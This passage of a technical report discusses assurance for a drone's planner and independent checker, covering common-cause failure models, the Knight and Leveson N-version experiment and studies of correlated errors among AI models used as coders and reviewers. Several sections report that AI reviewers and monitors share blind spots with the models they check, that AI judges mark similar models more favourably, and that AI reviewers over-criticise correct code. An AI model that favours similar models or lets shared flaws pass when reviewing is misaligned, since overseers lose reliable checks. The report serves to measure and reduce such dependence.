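The drone's second satellite receiver would score low in the signal category. A high score in one category may also have a drawback. For example, a company new to the field may add diversity but make basic errors that a more experienced one would avoid.

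Preckshot treats diversity as an addition to separation, not a substitute for it, and warns against multiplying the failure probabilities of blocks that count as identical. There is no agreement on how much diversity is enough. A book from the National Academies Press quotes 1996 NRC guidelines that accepted two digital systems with the same function as long as they came from different vendors, which the book calls "nameplate" diversity. This is hard to reconcile with Preckshot's example of relabelled circuit boards. Later NRC guidance gives strategies for choosing diversity once an analysis like Preckshot's has shown that a system needs it.

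The railway rules are the strictest about what counts as two independent functions. Under EN 50129, each function must be able to prevent the hazard alone, use a different approach or technology, and not rely on the other's outputs. The standard's example is the barriers and lights at a level crossing. It explicitly excludes a control function and its protection function, which roughly describes the planner and the checker. A railway assessor could therefore refuse to count the planner's 1 in 1,000 towards the target, although the standard still requires a function and its checker to be independent. CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026, so a new project would have to follow the 2026 rules.

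### Learned components

The twelve rows of the drone's table don't fully describe what two learned components can share. The boundary checker is a conventional program, but suppose the company adds a learned detector that warns it about unfamiliar camera images. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, divides the things that two AI models may have in common into six dimensions. The paper is about models that write, defend and attack software, but its dimensions carry over to the drone:

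| Dimension | Example of a shared weakness on the drone |
|---|---|
| Training data | No image in either training set shows smoke, so both models misread it |
| Base model | The company adapted both from one vision model, and the same odd pattern fools both |
| Training procedure and vendor | The vendor tested both on a set of images that contains no snow |
| Tools and context | One program shrinks the images for both and erases thin power cables |
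| Method of checking | Both judge by learned patterns, and neither measures a distance |
| Basis of the check | Both work from a written rule that is itself wrong |

Buying the models from different vendors deals with only part of this list, because vendors train on overlapping public data and may adapt the same base model. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs that nine AI models wrote. At least 62% of the programs had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same kinds of error. This is a good reason to doubt that models from different vendors fail independently, although models can make the same kinds of error without failing on the same task. Ghanem's central claim is that models with a shared origin fail together when they build, defend and test software. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet tested directly across all three jobs.

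Each dimension needs its own evidence. The company can audit the tools that both components use, compare the two models' mistakes on the same test images, and ask vendors to disclose their training data and base models. Ghanem recommends that whoever owns the requirement review the basis of the check, because a checker that follows a wrong rule will pass a test against that rule. A conventional calculation doesn't share a learned model's blind spots for the faults the calculation covers, which favours the current boundary checker.

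Ghanem's dimensions can matter even when the checker contains no learned part. If both teams use the same AI model to write code, the planner's software and the checker may contain the same mistake. If one model writes both the checker and its tests, those may also share a mistake. A human reviewer helps less than it seems if they read the model's verdict first, because people tend to adopt the model's assumptions. Ghanem therefore favours reviewers forming their own judgement before they see the verdict.

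### Writing out the independence claim

Kelly suggests putting the argument for independence in a separate module of the assurance case, to which other parts of the case can refer. If the company changes the planner but leaves the connections between the components alone, much of the module can then stay as it is. For the drone, the main claim is that shared causes take at most 1 flight in 2,000,000 out of the permitted area. It rests on seven subclaims:

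1. **The planner cannot disturb the checker.** The evidence is the circuit drawings, an inspection of the built drone, and tests in which the planner's computer overheats, crashes and floods the warning link with messages.
2. **No false position can mislead both.** The engineers show that the radar uses no satellite signals. They also feed false satellite positions to the planner in flight and confirm that the parachute opens in time.
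3. **No design error or wrong data defeats both.** The company provides separate surveys of the boundary, records of where the chips, software and tools came from, and a comparison in Preckshot's six categories.
4. **No outside event in the operating domain defeats both.** The evidence comes from heat, icing, vibration and radio interference tests with both components running.
5. **Maintenance does not undo the separation.** The company provides its work instructions and the results of checks after each job.
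6. **The analysis covers every shared item that matters.** Engineers who designed neither component search for omissions, using checklists from several industries and reports of past accidents.
7. **The causes that remain are rare enough together.** For hardware, the company can use failure records and beta factors. For design errors, it needs other grounds for a number, including measurements of how often the two components fail together.

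Kelly would also split the argument about the warning link into two parts. The first would show that the planner's response to a warning, right or wrong, can't make the checker less safe, and the second that the link itself can't carry a fault back to the checker. If the company later replaces the cable with a radio link, only the second part has to change.

Assessors can establish some subclaims much more firmly than others. An inspector can confirm that two processors have separate power supplies, but nobody can inspect a drone for causes missing from the list. A sceptical assessor should probably spend the most time on subclaims 6 and 7, and could start by asking who looked for the missing causes and what they found.

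## Calculating how much credit the checker earns

The drone's assurance case still needs an estimate of how often the planner and the checker fail on the same flight. The easy way to get one is to multiply their failure rates. Removing shared parts, tools and suppliers makes this estimate more reliable, but it can still be badly wrong because some flights are hard for both components.

### Why separately built components fail together

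A program that mishandles a situation will mishandle it again whenever exactly the same situation returns. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that engineers still need probabilities because nobody can predict when a program will next encounter a situation it gets wrong. Two programs fail together in the situations that both get wrong, so their joint failure rate depends on how far their two sets of mishandled situations overlap. The separate failure rates don't show how large this overlap is.

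Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, calculated how often programs written by teams that never communicate should be expected to fail together. They considered all the programs that programmers might write from one specification. The difficulty of a situation, θ, is the fraction of those programs that would fail in it. If a project picks two of the programs at random, both fail in that situation with probability θ². The joint failure rate is the average of θ² over the situations that arise in use.

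Suppose that half of all situations have a difficulty θ of 0 and half have a difficulty of 0.2. Each program fails 10% of the time on average, so multiplication predicts that both fail 1% of the time. They both fail 2% of the time, which is the average of θ², because all the failures occur in the same half. In general, the joint rate exceeds the product by the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies. Eckhardt and Lee conclude that separately written programs fail independently only if every situation that arises is equally difficult.

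A planner and a checker are not two programs from one specification, so each needs its own measure of difficulty. Littlewood and Miller added this in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which considers versions that teams develop by different methods. Let θ_A and θ_B be the chances that components A and B fail in a given situation, and let p_A and p_B be their averages. The covariance of the two difficulties is the average of (θ_A − p_A)(θ_B − p_B). Multiplying this out gives the average of θ_Aθ_B, minus p_A × p_B. The average of θ_Aθ_B is the joint failure rate, so

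joint failure rate = p_A × p_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the situations that are hard for one component tend to be hard for the other. It is zero if one component finds every situation equally hard. Ghanem adds that the covariance can't be negative if a single underlying difficulty makes both components worse.

### The drone in a weak satellite signal

In the drone's original design, the planner and the checker both use satellite positions. Suppose the signal is good on 99% of flights and weak on 1%. The "checker misses" column gives the chance that the checker would miss a planner error on each kind of flight.

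| Flights | Share of flights | Planner errs | Checker misses | Both fail, per million flights of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good signal | 99% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |
| Weak signal | 1% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25 |
| All | 100% | 0.000995 | 0.000995 | 25.2 |

Each component fails about 1 time in 1,000 on average, so multiplying the failure rates gives about 1 escape in a million flights. The true rate is about 25 times higher, at 25.2 in a million. A fleet that makes 2,000 flights a day would lose about 18 drones a year across the boundary instead of fewer than one.

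This can happen without any part breaking. Each component still works 95% of the time on a weak-signal flight, and the table is calculated as if their failures on such a flight were unrelated. If signal strength also varies among the weak-signal flights, and both components do worst where the signal is weakest, the joint failure rate will be higher still.

The table also shows what the company should fix. Making the checker ten times better on good-signal flights would lower the joint rate by less than 1%. Grounding the drones whenever the signal is weak would lower it to 1 in 4 million, but would cancel 1% of the flights.

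### When the covariance is negative

Two components can do better than independence if each is good at what the other finds hard. The ground radar that the company chose for its checker might achieve this. Suppose that weak satellite signals affect only the planner, on 1% of flights, and that heavy rain affects only the radar, on a different 1%. With the same failure probabilities as before, each component still averages about 1 in 1,000. On the difficult flights, however, one component fails with probability 0.05 and the other with probability 0.0005. The joint rate is then

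(0.98 × 0.0005²) + (0.02 × 0.05 × 0.0005) = 0.000000745

or about 1 in 1.3 million, a quarter less than multiplication predicts.

The engineers would have to show that the flights that are difficult for satellite navigation differ from those that are difficult for the radar. A tall building that reflects satellite signals may also block the radar's view, which would make the covariance positive again.

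Building the two components by different methods should do no harm, even without a negative covariance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* identifies the case that Eckhardt and Lee analysed, in which the same situations are hard for both components, as the worst possible. More exactly, if two components built by one method would fail together as often as two built by the other, a pair with one of each can't fail together more often.

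### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In the early 1980s, many engineers expected separately written programs to fail independently. They proposed running several side by side and taking a majority vote, a technique called N-version programming. The slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg already relied on pairs of programs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a direct test of whether such programs fail independently.

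Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program was a simple anti-missile system that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson corrected ambiguities that an earlier project had exposed in the specification, and they told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that a shared set would not filter out common faults.

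Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while only about 126 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. That difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

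The overall figure hides large differences between pairs. Knight and Leveson published the joint failures of each Virginia program with each Irvine program, and multiplying the separate failure rates gives the number to expect under independence:

| Pair of programs | Failures of each | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2.2 | 325 |
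| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, although the two were written at universities on opposite sides of the country. Programs 6 and 22 failed almost independently of each other. An engineer who knew only each program's failure rate could not have detected this difference between the pairs.

Some of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of those. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that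 would explain the common faults they examined.

### The dispute over the experiment

Proponents of N-version programming objected to the Knight and Leveson experiment for years, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The account of the critics' case here is drawn from that reply, so it comes from their opponents.

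The critics argued that classroom programmers had followed a casual process, and that 200 tests were far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only screened out unsuitable ones. The resulting programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, whereas those in an earlier UCLA experiment failed on 27%. Knight and Leveson conceded that this comparison may be unfair, because the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

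Avizienis and Lyu also objected that the task was too small to allow much diversity. The Virginia and Irvine specification was 6 pages long, while the one in their own later experiment was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that the longer document prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which leaves programmers less room to differ. They added that both tasks were small by industrial standards.

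The critics' most important claim was that a rigorous process gives different results. In the later UCLA experiment, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical. But counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because faults that look unrelated can make programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson found many such cases in their own programs, and found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence.

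A NASA-led team that included Kelly did test for independence. Its study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities. Knight and Leveson report that the study also rejected independence, although its development method closely resembled UCLA's. This result answers the critics' main claim better than any argument about the original programs could. Ghanem cites two 2026 preprints that repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial joint failure.

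Diversity still reduced failures in the experiment. On average, a vote among three of the 27 programs failed on about 4 inputs in 100,000, compared with 70 for a single program. That is a 17-fold improvement, but independence would have cut the rate to about 1 in a million. The result doesn't give a correction factor for other systems. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the task they used, and all 27 programs had the same job. The drone's checker has a different job from the planner, which may reduce the overlap in their failures, but the company can't assume that it does.

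Measuring the joint failure rate directly would take the 3 million flights that adding the checker was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the reliability levels life-critical systems require.

### A checker that may be perfect

The covariance is zero if one of the two quantities is the same in every situation. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) uses this to justify multiplication for a checker simple enough that it may be perfect. It replaces the checker's failure rate with the probability that the checker contains any fault that could ever make it fail.

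A checker is "perfect" here if it never violates the critical safety requirement, however long it operates. A perfect checker may still violate some minor detail of its specification, and a checker that meets its specification exactly isn't perfect if the specification is wrong.

For the drone, the proof goes as follows:

1. The drone leaves the area only if the planner errs and the checker misses the error.
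2. A perfect checker misses nothing, so every escape requires both a planner error and an imperfect checker.
3. Assume the worst about an imperfect checker, that it misses every planner error.
4. The chance of an escape is then at most the chance that the planner errs and the checker is imperfect.
5. The checker is either perfect or imperfect on all flights alike, so learning that it is imperfect doesn't change the chance that the planner errs on this flight. The two probabilities can be multiplied.

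If the planner errs on 1 flight in 1,000 and the checker has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound is

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

This calculation also holds for weak-signal flights. The planner may err most on these flights, but they don't make the checker's design any more likely to contain a fault. If the design does contain one, step 3 already assumes that the checker fails on every difficult flight.

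The result is an average over the checkers that the company might have built. If 100 companies used the same development process, 99 might produce a perfect checker and one a checker that misses everything. The 99 would have no escapes, and the other would have 1 in every 1,000 flights. The average would be 1 in 100,000, but no single company would have that rate. A regulator who accepts the average therefore accepts a small chance that the fleet's escape rate is much higher.

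Many parts of a real checker can't be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby leave out physical breakdowns for simplicity, so the company has to add the risk of a torn parachute separately. A monitor's measurements also match the danger it is meant to detect better in some situations than in others, so Littlewood and Rushby treat that match as a matter of reliability. The drone's position is one such measurement, so if the checker still used satellite positions, the sensor would reintroduce the covariance.

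### False activations

A checker can be perfect at catching errors and still open the parachute needlessly. Littlewood and Rushby therefore estimate a separate probability that it is imperfect in this respect. Their bound for such a checker is

rate of false activations ≤ probability of imperfection × rate of false activations if imperfect

Suppose the drone's checker has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect in this way, and an imperfect checker would cause a needless descent on 1 flight in 100. The bound is then 1 needless descent in 10,000 flights. Without evidence about how an imperfect checker behaves, the company would have to assume it caused one on every flight, and the bound would rise to 1 in 100.

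Missed errors are easier to keep rare because a miss does harm only when the planner errs. A false activation can happen on any flight, so the planner's good record doesn't make it less likely. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that if false activations do serious harm, the probability that the checker is imperfect may have to be as low as 1 in a million. Tests without a false activation can relax this to around 1 in 1,000, because they are evidence that even an imperfect checker would rarely activate needlessly. The overall risk per hour is the rate of missed errors times the harm each does, plus the rate of false activations times the harm each does. Failures of mechanisms that the planner and checker share count towards both rates.

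A monitor can also activate falsely while working exactly as its designers intended. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible and attributed it to a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while. Littlewood and Rushby think a monitor was probably the wrong design, because no monitor was likely to distinguish well between a real roll that fast and faulty data.

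### Where the probability of perfection comes from

Nobody can count imperfect checkers the way a tester counts missed demands. Demonstrating a 1 in 100 chance of imperfection by counting would take about 300 checkers from the same process, all known to be perfect. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) describe drawing a program at random from all those that comparable teams might build, but accept that this is a thought experiment.

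In practice the figure is an assessor's degree of belief. The assessor bases it on a simple design, a formal specification of the safety requirement, a proof that the code meets that specification, and testing without failures. One failure in testing disproves the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole checker instead of repairing it. They consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, and cite the good service record of aircraft software developed under strict guidelines. They also admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. For now, a sceptical regulator has little reason to accept 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100.

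### When the assessor's beliefs depend on each other

The product is valid if the two probabilities are known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them. Suppose she thinks the company is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful company's planner errs on 1 flight in 2,000, and its checker has a 0.5% chance of being imperfect. Both figures are three times as high for a careless company. Her average estimates are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but her average for the product is 1 in 80,000, rather than the 1 in 100,000 she would get by multiplying those averages. The difference is again due to covariance, this time between her beliefs about the two probabilities rather than from difficult flights.

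Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that something common to both components, such as a misunderstood requirement, makes failure certain. They argue that nothing else should link the two beliefs, so the rest can be multiplied. With a cautious C of 1 in 100,000, the bound becomes

C + (1/1,000 × 1/100) = 1/100,000 + 1/100,000 = 1/50,000

UK nuclear assessors use a similar limit for common causes. For the drone, this C alone is ten times the regulator's target, and a better checker wouldn't reduce it. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that either claims of extremely low risk deserve suspicion, or C is too crude because it mixes real common faults with dependence between beliefs. For a simple monitor that checks a safety property directly, they replace C with a term for shared mechanisms such as sensors, which engineers can reduce by design.

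Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) give a rule that does not require the beliefs to be independent, which Littlewood and Rushby quote as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that the planner errs on at most 1 flight in 1,000, and 90% confident that the checker's chance of being imperfect is at most 1 in 100. At worst, her doubts of 5% and 10% never overlap, so there is a 15% chance that at least one claim is false. She can therefore be at least 85% confident that the escape rate is at most 1 in 100,000.

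That is a weaker statement than it may seem, because it puts no limit on the other 15%. Suppose she is certain that the planner errs on no more than 1 flight in 100, but can't rule out that the checker is useless. Her average risk is highest if the doubts overlap as much as possible:

(0.05 × 0.01 × 1) + (0.05 × 0.001 × 1) + (0.90 × 0.001 × 0.01) = 0.000559

or about 1 in 1,800. Nearly all of this comes from the 5% of cases in which both claims are false. Reducing her doubts would therefore help the company far more than tightening either claim.

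### Combining belief with failure-free operation

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine test results with her prior beliefs while stating as few of those beliefs as possible. She might state only that she is 90% confident that the checker's design is perfect. The calculation then uses whichever distribution of the other 10% gives the most pessimistic result.

Suppose the checker has handled n demands without a miss. To find the worst average failure probability, it is enough to suppose that an imperfect checker has one fixed failure probability q, and to try every value of q. If θ now stands for the prior confidence in perfection, the average after the tests is

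(1 − θ) × q × (1 − q)^n / [θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q)^n]

A checker with a large q would almost certainly have failed a test, and a tiny q does little harm, so the worst value of q lies in between. With θ = 0.9 and n = 3,000, it is about 1 in 2,900, which gives an average failure probability of about 1 in 76,000. This worst-case average would be 1 in 10 with no tests, and about 1 in 11,000 after the same 3,000 tests with only 50% prior confidence.

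If the planner errs on 1 flight in 1,000, this suggests that the drone escapes on 1 flight in 76 million. With the same 90% confidence that the checker is perfect, Littlewood and Rushby's product gives a much higher risk, 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000. Their product leaves out the test results because it assumes that an imperfect checker misses every error. The Bayesian calculation relies fully on the tests, so if they include too few weak-signal flights, the 1 in 76 million is worthless, while the 1 in 10,000 still holds. The 90% also can't cover the parachute, which is known to be imperfect. A 1 in 100,000 chance of a shared misunderstanding would be about 760 times the 1 in 76 million risk.

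Testing may not even raise confidence that the checker is perfect. Zhao and colleagues report from their earlier work that, in the worst case, this confidence is unchanged after an infinite number of successful tests. A checker that fails once in a billion demands would also pass 3,000 tests, so passing them hardly distinguishes it from a perfect one. Zhao and colleagues found the worst-case results often too pessimistic to be useful. They suggested excluding prior beliefs that seem unreasonable, which requires the assessor to agree that those beliefs are unreasonable.

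Their 2017 paper replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", a failure probability no greater than some very small number ε. They give the example of a reactor protection system that expects 100 demands in its lifetime. An ε of 1 in 10,000 would give it about a 99% chance of never failing, which is nearly as good as perfection in practice. If p_A is the failure probability of the main component and p_B is now the chance that the checker isn't quasi-perfect, the bound is

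joint failure probability ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

The bound doesn't multiply ε by p_A, because a nearly perfect checker's rare failures might all occur when the main component fails. The bound therefore depends heavily on ε. With p_A = 1/1,000 and p_B = 1/100, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives a bound of about 1 in 9,200, far worse than the 1 in 100,000 for possible perfection. An ε of 1 in a million gives about 1 in 91,000. Zhao and colleagues find that, for some combinations of values, bounds based on near-perfection respond better to test results than those based on strict perfection. To benefit, the drone company would need strong grounds for believing that its checker would fail on no more than about 1 flight in a million, counting every flight as if the planner had erred on it.

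## Testing whether the two components fail together

The planner and the checker may not fail together in ordinary operation for millions of flights, so engineers can learn about shared failures much sooner by causing them on purpose. It makes sense to start with single faults on the ground, which are easy to stage and diagnose, and to finish with the planner's real errors, which are scarce.

### Causing failures on purpose

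The dependent failure analysis has already produced a list of shared items, which serves as the test plan. Engineers inject a fault into each item in turn and check that the drone stays inside its area. For example, they cut the voltage for a few milliseconds, set the time signal back by ten seconds, or heat the compartment that holds both computers. The fault has to go into the real shared item, because if the engineers cut the power to the planner alone, they assume the separation they are supposed to test.

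Suppose a voltage dip makes the planner hold its course towards the boundary, and the checker opens the parachute on time. The separate battery evidently protects the checker against that dip. The engineers still don't know what a longer dip would do or how often dips occur, and they can't inject a fault into a shared item that nobody listed. A test in which both components fail is more conclusive, because a single such result disproves the claim of independence for that cause.

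The engineers then overload the planner. They fill its memory, crash it with the motors at full power, restart it repeatedly, and have it flood the warning link with messages. Meanwhile they stage demands and time the checker, which has 3 seconds to detect the problem by radar and open the parachute. Suppose it takes 2.4 seconds when the planner is idle and 2.8 seconds when the planner is overloaded. The checker passes, but the planner's load is slowing it by a route that the analysis missed, and a heavier load might delay it further. Even identical times would rule out only interference under the loads tried, not a common cause of failure.

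Real conditions often get worse gradually, so engineers also degrade the inputs step by step and record where each component begins to fail. The planner and the checker now use different sensors, but tall buildings can interfere with both. Suppose that near such buildings the planner errs on 1 flight in 20 and the checker misses 1 in 50 of those errors. Both then fail on 1 flight in 1,000 there. If 1% of deliveries pass such a building, these flights alone take 10 drones per million deliveries out of the area, which is ten times the target. The tests provide the two failure rates, but the share of deliveries that pass such buildings has to come from delivery records.

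Finally, the engineers replay the planner's known errors to the checker. Two months of flying by the whole fleet yields about 120. For each error, they feed the checker the radar data recorded on that flight and see whether it raises the alarm in time. They need the original data because running the planner's bad route in a simulator with a clean radar signal would remove the building or storm that may have both caused the error and hidden the drone from the radar.

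If the checker catches all 120 errors, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate on the planner's real errors is below about 2.5%. That bound is far above the required 0.1%. But if a shared cause made the checker miss 1 planner error in 20, there would be only a 0.2% chance of seeing no misses in 120 replays. Replay can therefore reveal strong dependence but can't rule out weak dependence, and it tests only the alarm, not the parachute.

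### The coincident-failure ratio

Ghanem proposes a way to measure the dependence between two components. The coincident-failure ratio, ρ, is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate that independence would predict. A ratio of 1 means that the two fail independently, and a higher ratio means that they fail together more often than that. Ghanem's protocol is for AI models that write and check software:

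1. Choose the classes of flaw that matter. For each class, collect flaws that the writer made itself, flaws planted independently of the writer, and matching programs with no flaw.
2. Measure how often the writer's programs contain a flaw.
3. Measure how often the reviewer misses the planted flaws.
4. Measure what share of all the writer's programs are flawed and still pass review.
5. Divide the result of step 4 by the product of steps 2 and 3, separately for each class, and give a confidence interval.
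6. Repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

In an invented example, one model writes 3,000 programs, of which 300 contain a flaw, and another model reviews them. The reviewer misses 20 of 1,000 planted flaws, or 2%, but 30 of the writer's own 300, or 10%. The share of all programs that are flawed and pass review is 30 in 3,000, or 1%. Independence would predict 10% × 2%, or 0.2%, so

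ρ = 1% / 0.2% = 5

The writer's error rate cancels out, so dividing the 10% miss rate by the 2% miss rate gives the same answer, 5. A company that tested its reviewer only on planted flaws would expect only a fifth as many escapes as actually occur.

Ghanem asks for a confidence interval but leaves the formula open. A standard one for the ratio of two proportions uses logarithms:

standard error of ln ρ = √(1/30 − 1/300 + 1/20 − 1/1,000) = 0.281

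The 95% interval runs from 5 / e^(1.96 × 0.281) to 5 × e^(1.96 × 0.281), or from 2.9 to 8.7. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between the two miss rates. However, the formula treats every flaw as separate evidence. If the 30 missed flaws are all copies of one mistake, the real uncertainty is much greater.

### Why rare failures make the test expensive

The largest terms in the standard error are 1/30 and 1/20, so the precision depends almost entirely on the number of misses, and a good checker produces very few. If the drone's checker misses 1 staged demand in 1,000, the engineers need about 20,000 demands to see 20 misses, which takes 400 days at 50 a day. They also need 30 misses of the planner's real errors. With a true ratio of 5, the checker would miss 1 real error in 200, so the engineers would need 6,000 errors. The fleet produces two a day, so this would take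 more than eight years. With a ratio of 1, it would take 41 years.

The 120 successful replays are too few to rule out that the planner and checker fail together. The checker could still miss up to 2.5% of the planner's real errors. If it misses 0.1% of staged errors, its miss rate on real ones could be up to 25 times as high. Engineers can observe more misses by testing in difficult conditions, but they have to weight the results by how often those conditions occur in service.

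### Reading the ratio correctly

A reviewer can have a low ratio and still perform poorly. A reviewer that misses 12% of all flaws, whoever made them, has a ratio of 1 but lets through more of the writer's flaws than the reviewer in the example. The assurance case needs the escape rate, and the ratio mainly helps engineers find out why that rate is higher than they expected.

A high ratio can also have an innocent-looking cause. The writer's own flaws may simply be harder to find than the planted ones. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, write programs for 116 contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them. Their counts imply the following results for the drafts that failed:

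| Writer | Failed drafts | Still failing after Claude's review | Still failing after GPT-5.5's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 7 (21%) | 12 (36%) |
| Claude | 10 | 7 (70%) | 7 (70%) |

Claude failed to fix 70% of its own bad drafts but only 21% of GPT-5.5's, a ratio of 3.3. The few problems on which Claude wrote bad drafts were probably hard for both models, because GPT-5.5 also failed to fix 70% of those drafts. But ten drafts are too few to rule out a blind spot that Claude has as both writer and reviewer.

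The reason for a high ratio matters when the company chooses a remedy, but not when it calculates risk, because an undetected error does the same harm whatever its cause. A reviewer from another vendor may catch errors caused by one model's blind spot, but it won't help much with problems that are hard for every model.

Ghanem's protocol includes programs without flaws to test whether the reviewer rejects those too. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models tend to over-criticise correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5's reviews of Claude's drafts fixed 3 programs and broke 13 that had worked, which lowered the pass rate from 91% to 83%.

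### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

The boundary checker is a conventional program, but the company may add a learned detector to it or use AI models to write and test its code. Several studies have measured how much the errors of such models overlap.

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right, so a measure of their similarity has to remove the agreement expected by chance. If each is right 90% of the time and they err independently, both are right or both are wrong on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this kind of measure so that different wrong answers count as disagreement. They compared 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. More capable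 models made more similar mistakes, even when each was compared only with models from other developers.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, and the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time. But the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. The study found only correlations, so it doesn't establish that similarity causes the favouritism.

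When two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that this happened 60% of the time among 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a developer raised the figure by only 2 to 7 percentage points after controlling for other factors, and accurate models shared wrong answers more often than inaccurate ones when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

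These figures matter most for a checker that works out its own answer and compares it with the primary system's. Such a checker can detect an error if the two answers differ, but not if both systems give the same wrong answer. The figures can't be converted into a coincident-failure ratio, because they cover only the questions that both models got wrong and don't include the number of those questions.

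Voting among models has the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but that answer was often outvoted.

### The 1986 experiment with coding agents

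In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. They kept the missile-interceptor specification, the 200 acceptance tests and the million random inputs. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, AI model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. On the million inputs, 27 of those 48 never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

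That is a ratio of 3.7, compared with about 10 in 1986, but it understates the overlap because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs. Chance coincidences with that program account for roughly 85 of the expected 115. The 13 Pascal programs alone failed together on 419 inputs, compared with fewer than 3 expected by chance.

The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification requires. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary for a long, flat triangle. Programs in different languages and from different vendors' agents made this mistake. A few other programs compared angles in a way that is correct in exact arithmetic but gives different results within the specification's tolerance, much as some students' programs had done forty years earlier.

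Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence for using several agents' programs together. A majority vote of three programs failed on 131 inputs on average, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of this gain comes from outvoting the one poor program, since the other 47 average about 173 failures each. The worst three-program combinations still failed on 419 inputs, probably because two of the three programs shared the circle mistake.

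Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, asked the same question more broadly. They used 12 models, five programming languages and three prompt styles on 224 contest problems, and discarded programs that failed three basic tests. On average, 66% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. The figure was 72% for inputs at the limits of what the problem permits.

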